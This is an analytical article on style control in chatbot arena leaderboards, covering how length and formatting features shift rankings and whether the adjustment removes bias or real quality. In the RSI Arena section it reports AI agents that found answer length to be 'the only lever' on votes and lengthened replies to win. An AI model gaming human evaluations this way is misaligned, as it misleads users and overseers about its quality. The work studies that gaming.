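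| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, though every 95% confidence interval for the change included zero. On the Capabilities Index, the change was −0.014, with an interval from −0.079 to +0.054. The seven declines are not independent evidence, because the benchmarks share many models and strong models tend to do well on all of them. Controlling for all thirteen features lowered six of the seven correlations, but again no individual change was clear.

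So the comparison doesn't support the idea that the adjusted rankings measure capability better. The raw ranking may not be better either, since the intervals include changes in both directions. These benchmarks also focus on science, mathematics and programming, while many arena users ask for advice or help with writing.

The results were slightly different when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the Compar:IA ranking with four versions of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Controlling for formatting slightly increased agreement with all four, while controlling for all thirteen features slightly reduced it. The only change whose interval excluded zero was a 0.082 drop in the correlation with Chatbot Arena's overall raw ranking after the full adjustment. Agreement between two arenas is weaker evidence of capability because their voters may share the same tastes.

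Compar:IA applies style control to its public leaderboard by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Many readers would find the adjusted order more believable, but they would be judging it by other rankings and the models' reputations. Neither model was among the 38 matched with the Capabilities Index, so the benchmark comparison can't confirm either move. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

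### Search, scientific literature and loading time

The right features to control also depend on the chatbots' task, which is why Chatbot Arena returned its web-search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025. LMArena's changelog shows no reversal through late October 2026.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes from the first weeks of that arena, between March and May 2025. Length had a coefficient of 0.334 across all prompts but only 0.156 on requests for a specific fact. A correction based on the overall coefficient would therefore penalise long answers too much on factual questions and too little on some other kinds of prompt.

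Search answers also contain citations, which the four original features don't measure. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209. Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether the cited pages supported the claims. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have rewarded citations without opening many of them.

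A single column for citations would remove the credit for both useful and irrelevant ones. An analyst could instead control only for irrelevant citations, so that models keep the credit for useful ones. This requires a program to retrieve and read every cited page, and Miroyan and colleagues checked only a sample because of the cost.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different result in an arena for questions about scientific papers, where researchers cast more than 20,000 votes. In a sample of 3,000 votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, irrelevant or contradicting citations had one of −0.154, and the number of citations had one of only 0.039. These voters apparently noticed whether a source supported the claim, so controlling for citation count would be less useful here than in web search.

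SciArena also reduces differences in style before the vote. It asks the models for plain text without markdown, and a language model then makes the formatting consistent. Length still had a coefficient of 0.141, compared with about 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena. Zhao and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign of less length bias and more reliable votes. But if each coefficient refers to one standard deviation in its own dataset, it also depends on how much the answers vary in length. When all answers have similar lengths, one standard deviation is only a few words, so the coefficient will be small even if voters care about length as much as those in other arenas. The arenas also differ in their voters, prompts and answer formats.

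Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) controls for token count, the total number of markdown elements, and one feature outside the text, the difference in loading time. Answers that took longer to load won more often. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thinking, but warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Loading time overlaps with length, since longer answers take longer to generate.

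The table shows how each feature changed the rank of four models. Models can share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap.

| Model | No style features | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

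Controlling for markdown moved o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, up four places, but controlling for loading time and for length each moved it down, so the final column shows no net change. Scale AI used the models' output as their developers' servers returned it, and o3's often had no markdown. Asking for formatting in the prompt might have removed this disadvantage, so the markdown correction partly compensates for a setting rather than a lasting trait of the model.

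Controlling for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking to 7th place, but controlling for all three features together left it in 3rd. Loading time was probably less strongly associated with winning once length was also controlled for. An analyst who tested only loading time would have concluded that much of this model's success came from its slowness.

Arenas may also need columns for how a battle started. Chatbot Arena began inserting battles into ordinary chats in March 2026 and started counting their votes in its rankings in May. Besides the advantage for the left-hand answer, LMArena found that a model did better in these battles if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, and it added a column for this. LMArena also uses this column for the search leaderboard, even though that leaderboard has no style correction.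 Scale AI includes a similar term for the model the user was already talking to.

### A procedure for choosing the features

For each candidate feature, an analyst can ask what a reader would lose if a model stopped using it. Removing bold type usually loses no information, so it is a good feature to control for. Features that carry content, such as citations that give the reader a source, should be left out of the main adjustment or controlled for only in a separate ranking that readers can compare with the main one. Length falls between these two kinds of feature.

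Analysts should settle this list before seeing the adjusted ranking. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep adding features until a favoured model reaches the top. The counts should cover only what the voter had seen, not hidden reasoning or anything written after the vote.

The analyst should next fit the regression with each feature alone, then with each family, and finally with all the features together. Every fit should include the model columns. Some measurements will be missing for some answers, so every fit should also use the same battles. If a coefficient falls sharply when other features are added, as the one for lists did in the French data, the analyst should not report it as the effect of that feature. Before including two nearly identical measurements, such as TTR and MATTR, the analyst should check what happens when either one is removed.

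Unstable coefficients do not always make the ranking unstable. Suppose bold text and lists nearly always appear together. Coefficients of 0.10 for bold and 0.02 for lists might then fit the votes about as well as the reverse. A model one standard deviation ahead in both gets the same correction either way, about 21 points. A model that uses bold text without lists would get a correction of 17 points in one case and 3 in the other. The analyst should therefore look for models with unusual combinations of features and report how much their scores depend on the choice.

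Further checks can show whether the coefficients are stable. The analyst can repeat the fit using only randomly chosen pairs of models. When Zilinskas and colleagues did this, the estimated effects of bold and MATTR hardly changed, but the effect of length fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. Resampling whole weeks of votes can show whether one period dominates the result. If the data identify voters, resampling all of a person's votes together is better than treating the votes as independent. This was impossible for Compar:IA because its data had no user identifiers. Finally, the analyst can set aside some of the votes and see whether each extra feature improves the predictions for them. The loss is more useful for this than the percentage of winners predicted correctly, because it also reflects small improvements in the probabilities.

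The analyst should then sort the prompts by task and check a sample of the labels by hand. Miroyan and colleagues checked their automatic labels on 150 prompts in several languages and found strong agreement with people. A separate regression for each task lets both the model scores and the style coefficients vary, but it needs many votes per task. With less data, a single regression can keep one score per model and give each style feature a different coefficient for each task. If those coefficients clearly differ between tasks, the correction should use the task-specific values. The raw ranking is the safer default for tasks that have too few votes to estimate the coefficients or that depend on features nobody has measured.

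## Checking how far the ranking moves and whether style can still raise it

Once the analyst has chosen the style features, the same votes give two rankings of the models, one adjusted for style and one unadjusted. The difference between a model's two scores estimates how much its measured style raised or lowered the unadjusted score. Style can still affect the adjusted score, because a developer can change a model's answers in ways that the regression corrects badly or not at all.

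### Reading the two rankings side by side

In August 2024, LMSYS published its first comparison, which ranked twenty leading models on the raw votes, then with length controlled, with markdown controlled, and with both controlled. The table shows seven of the models. The last two columns cover "hard prompts", more demanding requests that by LMArena's count made up about a third of prompts in 2025.

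| Model | Raw | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
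| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The first four models in the table tied for 6th place in the raw ranking, along with a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. This put two small, cheap models level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama. After the full correction, the five models ranged from 4th to 18th.

The middle columns show the effect of each correction alone. Grok-2-mini fell to 15th with either one, so its answers were probably both longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals'. GPT-4o-mini fell two places with length controlled and five with markdown controlled, which suggests that formatting had raised its rank more than length had. The May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose two places with length controlled, fell three with markdown controlled, and stayed 10th with both. It probably wrote short answers with a lot of markdown, so the two corrections cancelled out.

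The result for Claude 3 Opus is harder to interpret. It did best when only markdown was controlled, although controlling only for length also raised it. This is probably because the markdown-only regression overcorrects, since its list coefficient also picks up part of the effect of length. That error would have helped a model that wrote plain answers of ordinary length. The single-feature columns help explain why a model moved, but only the joint fit should be used as the adjusted ranking.

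A model's place is a crude measure of how far it moved, because models can share a place and one can gain points without changing place. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, yet it was 6th overall both before and after. On hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini was 7th with either correction alone and 11th with both. Seven other models shared 7th place in the joint fit, so a modest further loss of points could have taken it below several of them at once.

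Comparing scores is better, as long as both rankings use the same votes and models. LMArena fixes an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points every time it calculates the leaderboard, so the analyst should first subtract each ranking's average score from its scores, as with Scale AI's anchor model. To see what the correction means for a pair of models, the analyst can then convert the gap between them into an expected win rate, once from the raw scores and once from the adjusted ones.

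### The adjusted ranking as the default

Style control began as an option. A copy of the leaderboard from early 2025, hosted on Hugging Face, lists the raw rank first and the adjusted rank in a second column. A preview version of Grok-3 shares 1st place in the raw ranking and is 3rd in the adjusted one. The adjusted ranking has been the default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study that reused Chatbot Arena's method.

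Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset. The rankings for text, images shown to a chatbot, web search and documents come with and without style control, so anyone can repeat the comparison above for a later date or another model. The rankings for web development and for generating images and video come in only one version.

LMArena also checked whether the style coefficients changed over time and found them "fairly stable" in votes from April to July 2025. Voters' preference for long, formatted answers had apparently not weakened, so a correction estimated from older votes would still have roughly suited the newer ones.

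Some scores no longer come from people's votes on the model being scored. Arena launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEval estimates a new model's score before enough people have voted on it. Arena trains a reward model, a program that gives a single answer a numerical score, on millions of past votes. It then gives the new model real prompts that another model has already answered, and the reward model scores both answers. Arena converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the new model wins, such as 70%. The regression combines these probabilities with people's votes on the other models.

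Arena says that the rest of the calculation follows its usual ranking method exactly. If so, the text scores should include the style correction, though Arena's description of AutoEval doesn't mention style. The correction would be needed because a reward model trained on votes learns the voters' taste for length. It could still be slightly wrong, because the style coefficients would come mostly from human votes. If the reward model favoured long answers a little more than people do, the correction wouldn't remove that extra preference, and a wordy new model would score slightly too high.

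Arena tested AutoEval by training the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. AutoEval also picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart. These results are good evidence that AutoEval predicts the live ranking, but they can't show that either ranking is free of style effects, because people's votes and the reward model share those effects.

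### How a change of style could still pay

Suppose a developer makes a model's answers longer. Voters respond, and the model's log-odds of winning rise by some amount *d*. The regression attributes part of that rise to length, namely the length coefficient γ multiplied by the increase in the standardised length feature, Δz. The adjusted score therefore changes by

d − γΔz

Lengthening a model's answers leaves its adjusted score unchanged only if voters reward the extra text in those answers exactly as much as they reward extra text on average. With the 2024 coefficient, the adjustment subtracts 43 points for an increase of one standard deviation in length. If the longer answers bring in enough extra votes to add 60 points, the model still gains 17, but if they add only 30, it loses 13. One model has too little weight in a large arena to change γ much by itself.

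A developer could therefore add length only where voters value it more than average, such as when someone asks for a detailed plan. The four-feature regression also makes no correction for style changes it doesn't measure, such as sounding more confident or complimenting the user's question, as long as the answers stay the same length.

An analyst can partly test whether style still raises a model's score by running the model twice on the same prompts, once normally and once with an instruction to write longer or more heavily formatted answers. If the correction works, the two versions should have the same adjusted score. Arena-Hard's developers used this design in 2024 on their benchmark, in which an LLM judge replaces the voters, and compared the scores before and after style control. The test covers only the features that the instruction changes, so passing it with longer answers and more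 lists would not show whether flattery still raises the score.

The best-known case of a developer tuning a model to voters' taste came in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. The one on Chatbot Arena was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this model was customised to optimise for human preference. The platform published more than 2,000 battles, promised to add the public version of Maverick from Hugging Face, and tightened its rules for developers.

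Style control lowered the experimental Maverick in Chen and colleagues' ranking. But tuning a model on human preferences changes all its response patterns at once, including ones the style controls don't include, so the size of the drop doesn't measure everything the model gained from tuning.

In September 2025, LMArena began marking scores as "preliminary" for models that developers had tested anonymously on Chatbot Arena before release. The label remained until a model had collected enough new votes after its release. This helps if voters or prompts change after the launch, but not if the released model has the same crowd-pleasing style as the tested one.

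### Ten chatbots built from the same base

The most detailed evidence on whether style can still raise a score comes from *RSI Arena*, which Huang and colleagues ran in September and October 2026. They had ten AI models work as agents, each training a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model, which had learned to continue text but not to behave as an assistant. Each agent chose the data and wrote the training code itself, with six days, up to 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls.

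People then compared the ten chatbots in blind battles at the COLM 2026 conference in San Francisco and online. NVIDIA Instruct, the company's own chatbot built from the same base, joined on the third day as a reference. Because every competitor started with the same underlying knowledge, much of the difference between them should come from how they were trained to answer.

Huang and colleagues applied Chatbot Arena's correction with the same four features. When neither answer contained a feature, they set the difference to 0. They dropped votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers and left web-search battles out of the ratings. That left 795 votes in the first stage, or about 145 per model, whereas Chatbot Arena asks for 1,000 before it lists a model.

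The coefficients are correspondingly uncertain. The table gives them in points for a one-standard-deviation advantage, with 95% intervals for both stages of the study. It also includes the 2024 Chatbot Arena values on the same scale.

| Feature | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 29 (−6 to 64) | 68 (42 to 97) | 43 |
| List items | 51 (20 to 84) | 39 (11 to 64) | 5 |
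| Headers | −1 (−33 to 30) | 20 (−3 to 44) | 4 |
| Bold spans | 39 (5 to 77) | −1 (−28 to 28) | 3 |

The first-stage interval for length includes zero. Length appears to matter more than twice as much in the second stage, but the two intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues write that headers had no effect in the first stage, but the interval includes effects of about 30 points in either direction. Lists differ most clearly from the 2024 results, because both intervals lie entirely above the old value of 5 points.

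The raw win rate of longer answers suggests a larger effect of length than the regression does. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes in which the lengths differed. Its win rate rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. A 72% win rate corresponds to a gap of 164 points, far more than the 29 points per standard deviation that the regression assigns to length. Most of the discrepancy arises because the better chatbots tended to write more and because long answers also contain more lists and bold text, which have their own columns in the regression.

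On the raw votes, NVIDIA Instruct led the ranking with 1,182 points, ahead of the chatbot trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had 1,161. Style control reversed their order at the top, with adjusted scores of 1,094 for NVIDIA Instruct and 1,095 for the Astra-trained model. The reversal isn't meaningful, because the adjusted intervals overlap, running from 990 to 1,200 for NVIDIA Instruct and from 1,040 to 1,154 for the Astra-trained model. The raw and adjusted scores can be compared directly because Huang and colleagues set the average model to 1,000 in both rankings.

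The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which often gave very short answers, ranked last both before and after the correction, with a raw score of 796 and an adjusted score of 887. The raw scores imply that NVIDIA Instruct would beat it 90% of the time, and the adjusted scores imply 77% if their answers matched in style. The correction narrowed the spread across the ten agents' models from 365 points to 208.

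Chatbots with longer answers still tended to score higher after the correction. The rank correlation between a model's median answer length and its score was 0.78 in the raw ranking and 0.72 in the adjusted one. This could be because better training also produces fuller answers, or because the correction was too weak. With only ten models and wide intervals, we can't tell which. Style control also barely changed the correlation between scores and benchmark progress, which was 0.73 for raw scores and 0.72 for adjusted scores.

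### Training on the votes

For the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 battles its own chatbot had played, with the voters' choices. It then had three more days to improve the chatbot. Huang and colleagues told the agents nothing about what the votes contained, so an agent had to discover the preference for long answers before it could exploit it.

At least one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) and its training answers to produce longer replies. Another agent chose between versions of its chatbot using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length alone did. Other changes addressed real faults, such as incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals.

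The improved chatbots were compared in a new arena with new questions, and only NVIDIA Instruct appeared in both arenas. The table shows the gap between NVIDIA Instruct and five of the ten chatbots. The adjusted gaps come from Huang and colleagues, and the raw gaps are calculated from their published scores.

| Chatbot trained by | Median answer, in tokens | Raw gap to NVIDIA Instruct | Adjusted gap to NVIDIA Instruct |
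| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | −21 → −93 | +1 → +7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −386 → −81 | −207 → −35 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −199 → −102 | −92 → −24 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −246 → −155 | −160 → −62 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −220 → −205 | −112 → −125 |

The Astra-trained model shows the correction working as intended. Its answers became much shorter and it fell further behind in the raw ranking, but its adjusted position hardly changed. Voters still preferred NVIDIA Instruct in direct comparisons, where it won 39 and lost 18 of 65 battles against the Astra-trained model in a late extra round. The adjusted ranking has the two models tied, but this is a prediction for answers of equal length and formatting, and the answers those voters saw were not matched in this way.

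Longer answers did not always raise the adjusted score. The Kimi-trained model wrote longer answers and lost 13 points, while the Step-trained model gained 98 with answers of the same length as before. The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 even though its agent didn't train on the votes. The model's median progress on benchmarks fell from 57% to 39% of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs read. It also gave far more help with harmful requests.

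Eight of the ten models narrowed their adjusted gap, but these results are not independent because every gap is measured against NVIDIA Instruct, whose first-stage score has an interval 210 points wide. If that score was too high by chance, all ten gaps would tend to narrow in the next stage even if no chatbot had improved. The median gain of 28 points is well within that uncertainty.

The DeepSeek-trained model is the strongest candidate for a real gain. Its adjusted gap narrowed by 172 points, with a rough range of 30 to 310 if the published intervals are treated as independent. That range is somewhat too high, because this model improved the most of the ten and started with the lowest rating, so luck probably exaggerates the change. But the model also improved on measures that don't depend on the reference alone, rising from last of eleven to fourth and from 113 points below the average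 model to 19 above it.

Its raw gap narrowed by 305 points, so the style columns account for about 133 of them. The remaining 172 could have several sources, but some of it probably reflects better content. In the first stage, 21% of this chatbot's answers had fewer than 150 characters, or about 25 words, which is too short for much of an explanation. The regression adjusts for the average effect of extra text, so if a model goes from fragments to complete answers, any benefit above that average remains in its score. The agent also wrote a new system prompt telling the chatbot never to refuse a harmless request, and style control should not remove the improvement from answering instead of refusing.

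Another part may be an effect of length that the regression failed to remove. A 61-token answer has a length ratio of −0.74 against a 400-token rival, and the correction assumes that the penalty from voters grows linearly up to that point. If people dislike one-line replies much more than a linear penalty implies, the first adjusted score was still too low because of length. Writing answers of normal length would then raise the adjusted score without improving the content.

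The agent's training method could also have introduced unmeasured style. The agent took the winning answers from its decisive battles, repeated them sixty times in the training data, and mixed them with public instruction data. The chatbot would have learned the tone and phrasing of those answers along with their content, and the regression did not control for tone or phrasing.

The benchmark results are inconclusive. The model's median progress rose by only 4 percentage points. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 14.9 to 26.9, while its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, fell from 23.0 to 20.3. It improved clearly on WildBench, a test of ordinary chat, but an LLM judge scores WildBench and may also favor longer answers.

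The size of the change in length is also somewhat uncertain. Huang and colleagues give the first-stage median as 61 tokens in one place and 473 characters in another. But 473 characters of English text is usually about 100 tokens or more, so the two figures may describe different sets of answers.

None of the agents was trying to beat the adjusted ranking. Their instructions offered a bonus for a better model and mentioned human evaluators, but not style control, so *RSI Arena* can't show how much a developer could gain by exploiting weaknesses in the correction. Huang and colleagues have released the chatbots, so another team could run a sharper test by putting both versions of the DeepSeek-trained model in one arena, along with a copy of the newer version limited to answers as short as the older one's. Comparing the older version with the length-limited copy would show how much the model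 had improved apart from length.

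## Deciding whether the adjustment removes bias or real quality

When the DeepSeek-trained chatbot in *RSI Arena* switched from one-line replies to full answers, its replies became longer and probably better. The main objection to style control comes from cases like this. A longer answer may win because it includes a step, a warning or an example that the shorter one leaves out. If so, subtracting the effect of length also removes real quality from the model's rating.

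When LMSYS introduced the method, it acknowledged that longer answers can also be better ones. Its example was a question that requires reasoning, where a model that works step by step produces a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. If a regression includes length but not reasoning, the length coefficient will include the effects of both.

### Confounder or mediator

Whether an analyst should control for a variable depends on how it relates to the supposed cause and the outcome. A confounder influences both. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to its best surgeon, for example, the severity of the illness influences both who operates and who survives, so a fair comparison of surgeons has to adjust for it. A mediator lies on the path from the cause to the outcome. If the best surgeon saves lives by taking more time over each operation, adjusting for operating time would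 hide part of that surgeon's skill.

We can draw a chatbot battle as a diagram with four boxes: model, content, length and vote. Arrows run from model to content and from model to length, because some models use more words than others for the same content. An arrow also runs from content to length, since explaining more takes more words. Content and length each have an arrow to vote. No arrow runs from length back to model, because the site chooses the two models before either has written anything.

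In this diagram, length is a mediator between the model and the vote, but LMSYS calls it a confounder and expects that including it will make the coefficients "more reflective of the model's intrinsic ability". That label makes sense if we are interested in the effect of the model's ability rather than of the model as a whole. A developer might have trained a capable model to be wordy for unrelated reasons, and length would then distort the comparison of abilities. But this assumes that length is separate from ability, which the objection disputes. LMSYS also wrote that the definition of a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

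Content is a confounder when estimating how much length itself influences votes. It affects both an answer's length and its chance of winning, but the regression doesn't include it. The length coefficient therefore combines voters' preference for long answers with their preference for what the extra words contain.

### Predicting the result at equal length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach that Chatbot Arena adapted a few months later. The paper describes length as an "undesirable mediator" but sometimes calls it a confounder.

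AlpacaEval gives each model the same 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to these judgements with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and calculated the win rate from the other terms. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

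"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" is meant to estimate the model's direct causal effect on the judge, which is the part that does not pass through length. Chatbot Arena's adjusted scores are meant to do the same.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. After the correction, these win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this increase was only moderate (p = 0.07).

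The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena suggests that the LLM judge had rewarded length more than people do. Chatbot Arena had no style control at the time, so its ranking still included human voters' own preference for length. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether people are right to reward length, and it doesn't prove that length is a bias.

Dubois and colleagues also found a case where the correction clearly credited a model with quality it didn't have. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers nearly always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do far better at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

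They reduced this to 12.2% by penalising large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes losses to the model before attributing them to length. AlpacaEval is unusually vulnerable to this trick because it estimates a separate length coefficient for every model, whereas Chatbot Arena uses one coefficient for all models.

### The same votes from padding and from completeness

Votes alone can't show whether the adjustment removes bias or real quality, as the following example illustrates. Suppose models A and B have been compared 4,000 times, A's answers are on average one standard deviation longer, and the length coefficient is 0.25. The table shows how often A won, depending on how much longer its answer was.

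| A's advantage in length | Battles | Won by A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 50% |
| One standard deviation | 2,000 | 56% |
| Two standard deviations | 1,000 | 62% |

A won 56% of the battles, so its raw lead is about 43 points. But when the answers were equally long, A won only half the time. The length column therefore accounts for the whole pattern, and A's adjusted lead is zero.

Suppose A's extra words are padding. A repeats the question, says everything twice and ends with a summary, while B gives the same information in fewer words, but voters favor A because they like the look of a long answer. The adjusted lead of zero is then correct, because A is no better than B.

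In another case, voters don't care about length, but A's extra words contain useful steps that B leaves out. The extra help is proportional to the extra length, so when A writes no more than B, its answer is no more complete and the two win equally often. Voters would cast the same votes as in the padding case, but here A deserves its 43 points and the adjustment should not remove them.

The regression uses only the models, the lengths and the winners. These are identical in both cases, so the coefficients are too. Because each model's answers vary in length, the regression can separate the effect of length from that of the model, but not from that of completeness, which varies along with length.

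A taste for bulk and a preference for completeness would also produce the same table if both were present. If the taste for bulk contributes 0.15 to the coefficient and completeness contributes 0.10, A's correct lead is 17 points. The raw ranking then overstates A's lead by 26 points, and the adjusted ranking understates it by 17.

### How the adjustment can remove too little

The opposite error occurs when long answers tend to be worse in some way that voters notice. Suppose voters' taste for length adds 0.35 per standard deviation, or 61 points, but the longer answers also ramble and contain more mistakes, which subtracts 0.10. The length coefficient will again be 0.25. The adjustment will then subtract 43 points from a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer, although their length gained it 61, leaving it 17 points too high.

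Controlling for length can remove credit a model earned for thorough explanations, while bias from unmeasured style, such as flattery, remains. The adjusted score is therefore not necessarily closer to the model's real quality than the raw score.

Zilinskas and colleagues tried to use the French votes to separate bias from quality. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60 before style control and 0.46 after it. Better models may structure their answers better, or formatting may raise ratings in ways that style control only partly removes. They concluded that the data fitted both explanations and couldn't show how much each contributed.

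### What judges do with answers of known quality

Researchers can learn more by using answers whose faults they already know. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) created answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This supports the view that judges reward the appearance of quality, although an answer that is too short may also omit something the reader needs.

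Wu and Aji then had evaluators rate separate aspects of each answer, such as accuracy, instead of making one overall choice. This improved the language models' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowd workers' evaluations. So asking voters to focus on accuracy may not be enough to remove the effect of style.

A medical study supports the same conclusion. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared the answers chatbots gave to clinical cases and found that winning answers were systematically longer. But the models that did well in these comparisons tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria. Safety is only part of what makes a medical answer good, so the winning answers may still have been more informative.

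*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) supports the completeness explanation. In controlled experiments with LLM judges, longer answers did better because they contained more information. The paper still proposes comparing answers of similar length. This is a sensible way to find out which model writes the better answer at a given length, but it gives a model no credit for including more information in a longer answer.

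### Showing the same content in two formats

A more direct test holds the content fixed and changes only the format. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a language model to write pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of these pairs with the markdown rendered as headers, bullets and bold type. Five LLM judges compared the same pairs.

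Soumik also tested how the LLM judges responded to length. In 50 pairs, one answer was meant to be a longer version of the other with no new facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped about 40% of the way through. A judge biased toward length should favor the longer answer in both sets, while one that judges only content should favor it only in the second.

The table shows the results. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

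| Judge | Chose markdown | Padding score | Chose the complete answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −0.04 | 96% |
| Two people | 57% | not tested | not tested |

Four of the five LLM judges chose markdown far more often than the two people did. Three of the five favoured padding, while Claude and GPT-4o did not. The LLM judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

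The human result is much weaker evidence. One person chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik had excluded a third person who picked the first answer every time. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could be between 44% and 70%. On the rating scale, markdown could have anything from a disadvantage of about 42 points to an advantage of about 147. One of the two people also knew what the study was testing.

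Soumik calls the LLM judges' preference a bias because human readers don't share it. That definition is reasonable for a study of LLM judges, but it takes human preference as the standard, so we can't use it to determine whether the human preference is itself a bias.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and used a language model to rewrite answers to increase a chosen feature, such as length or list formatting. They then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Because both texts in a pair had been through the rewriter, any side effects of rewriting should have been similar. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the result.

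Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time. If that figure applies to the reward models, the human majority must have chosen the list in at least roughly three quarters of the pairs. But majority voting exaggerates a preference. If each person independently chose the list 67% of the time, the majority of three would choose it about 74% of the time.

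This suggests that list formatting can win votes even when the content stays nearly the same. The test is less useful for length. In the published example, the short answer says that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress, while the long one adds jogging for 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol levels. A preference for or against the long answer could come from its length, its new information or its more technical language. LLM judges differed from people more on length and vagueness than on the other features, so Soumik's padding results may not apply to human voters.

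### What a randomised trial would need

In August 2024, LMSYS said it planned to run randomised trials of length and markdown. Arena's copy of the post by Li and colleagues still lists these trials as future work, and no results seem to have been published since. The platform's next extension of style control, Chen and colleagues' work on tone and emoji, again used regression. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

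Such a trial would be simple for markdown. In a small share of battles, the site could generate one answer and show it twice, once as written and once with the markup removed, in random left-right order. Because the content is the same, any consistent preference must come from the formatting. The site would have to leave out answers with tables or long blocks of code, since they may be unreadable as plain text.

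The trial would need far more votes than Soumik had. In the earlier example of a heavily formatted answer, markdown added about 16 points, or a 52.3% win rate. A trial needs about 3,700 independent votes, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A large arena could collect that many fairly easily.

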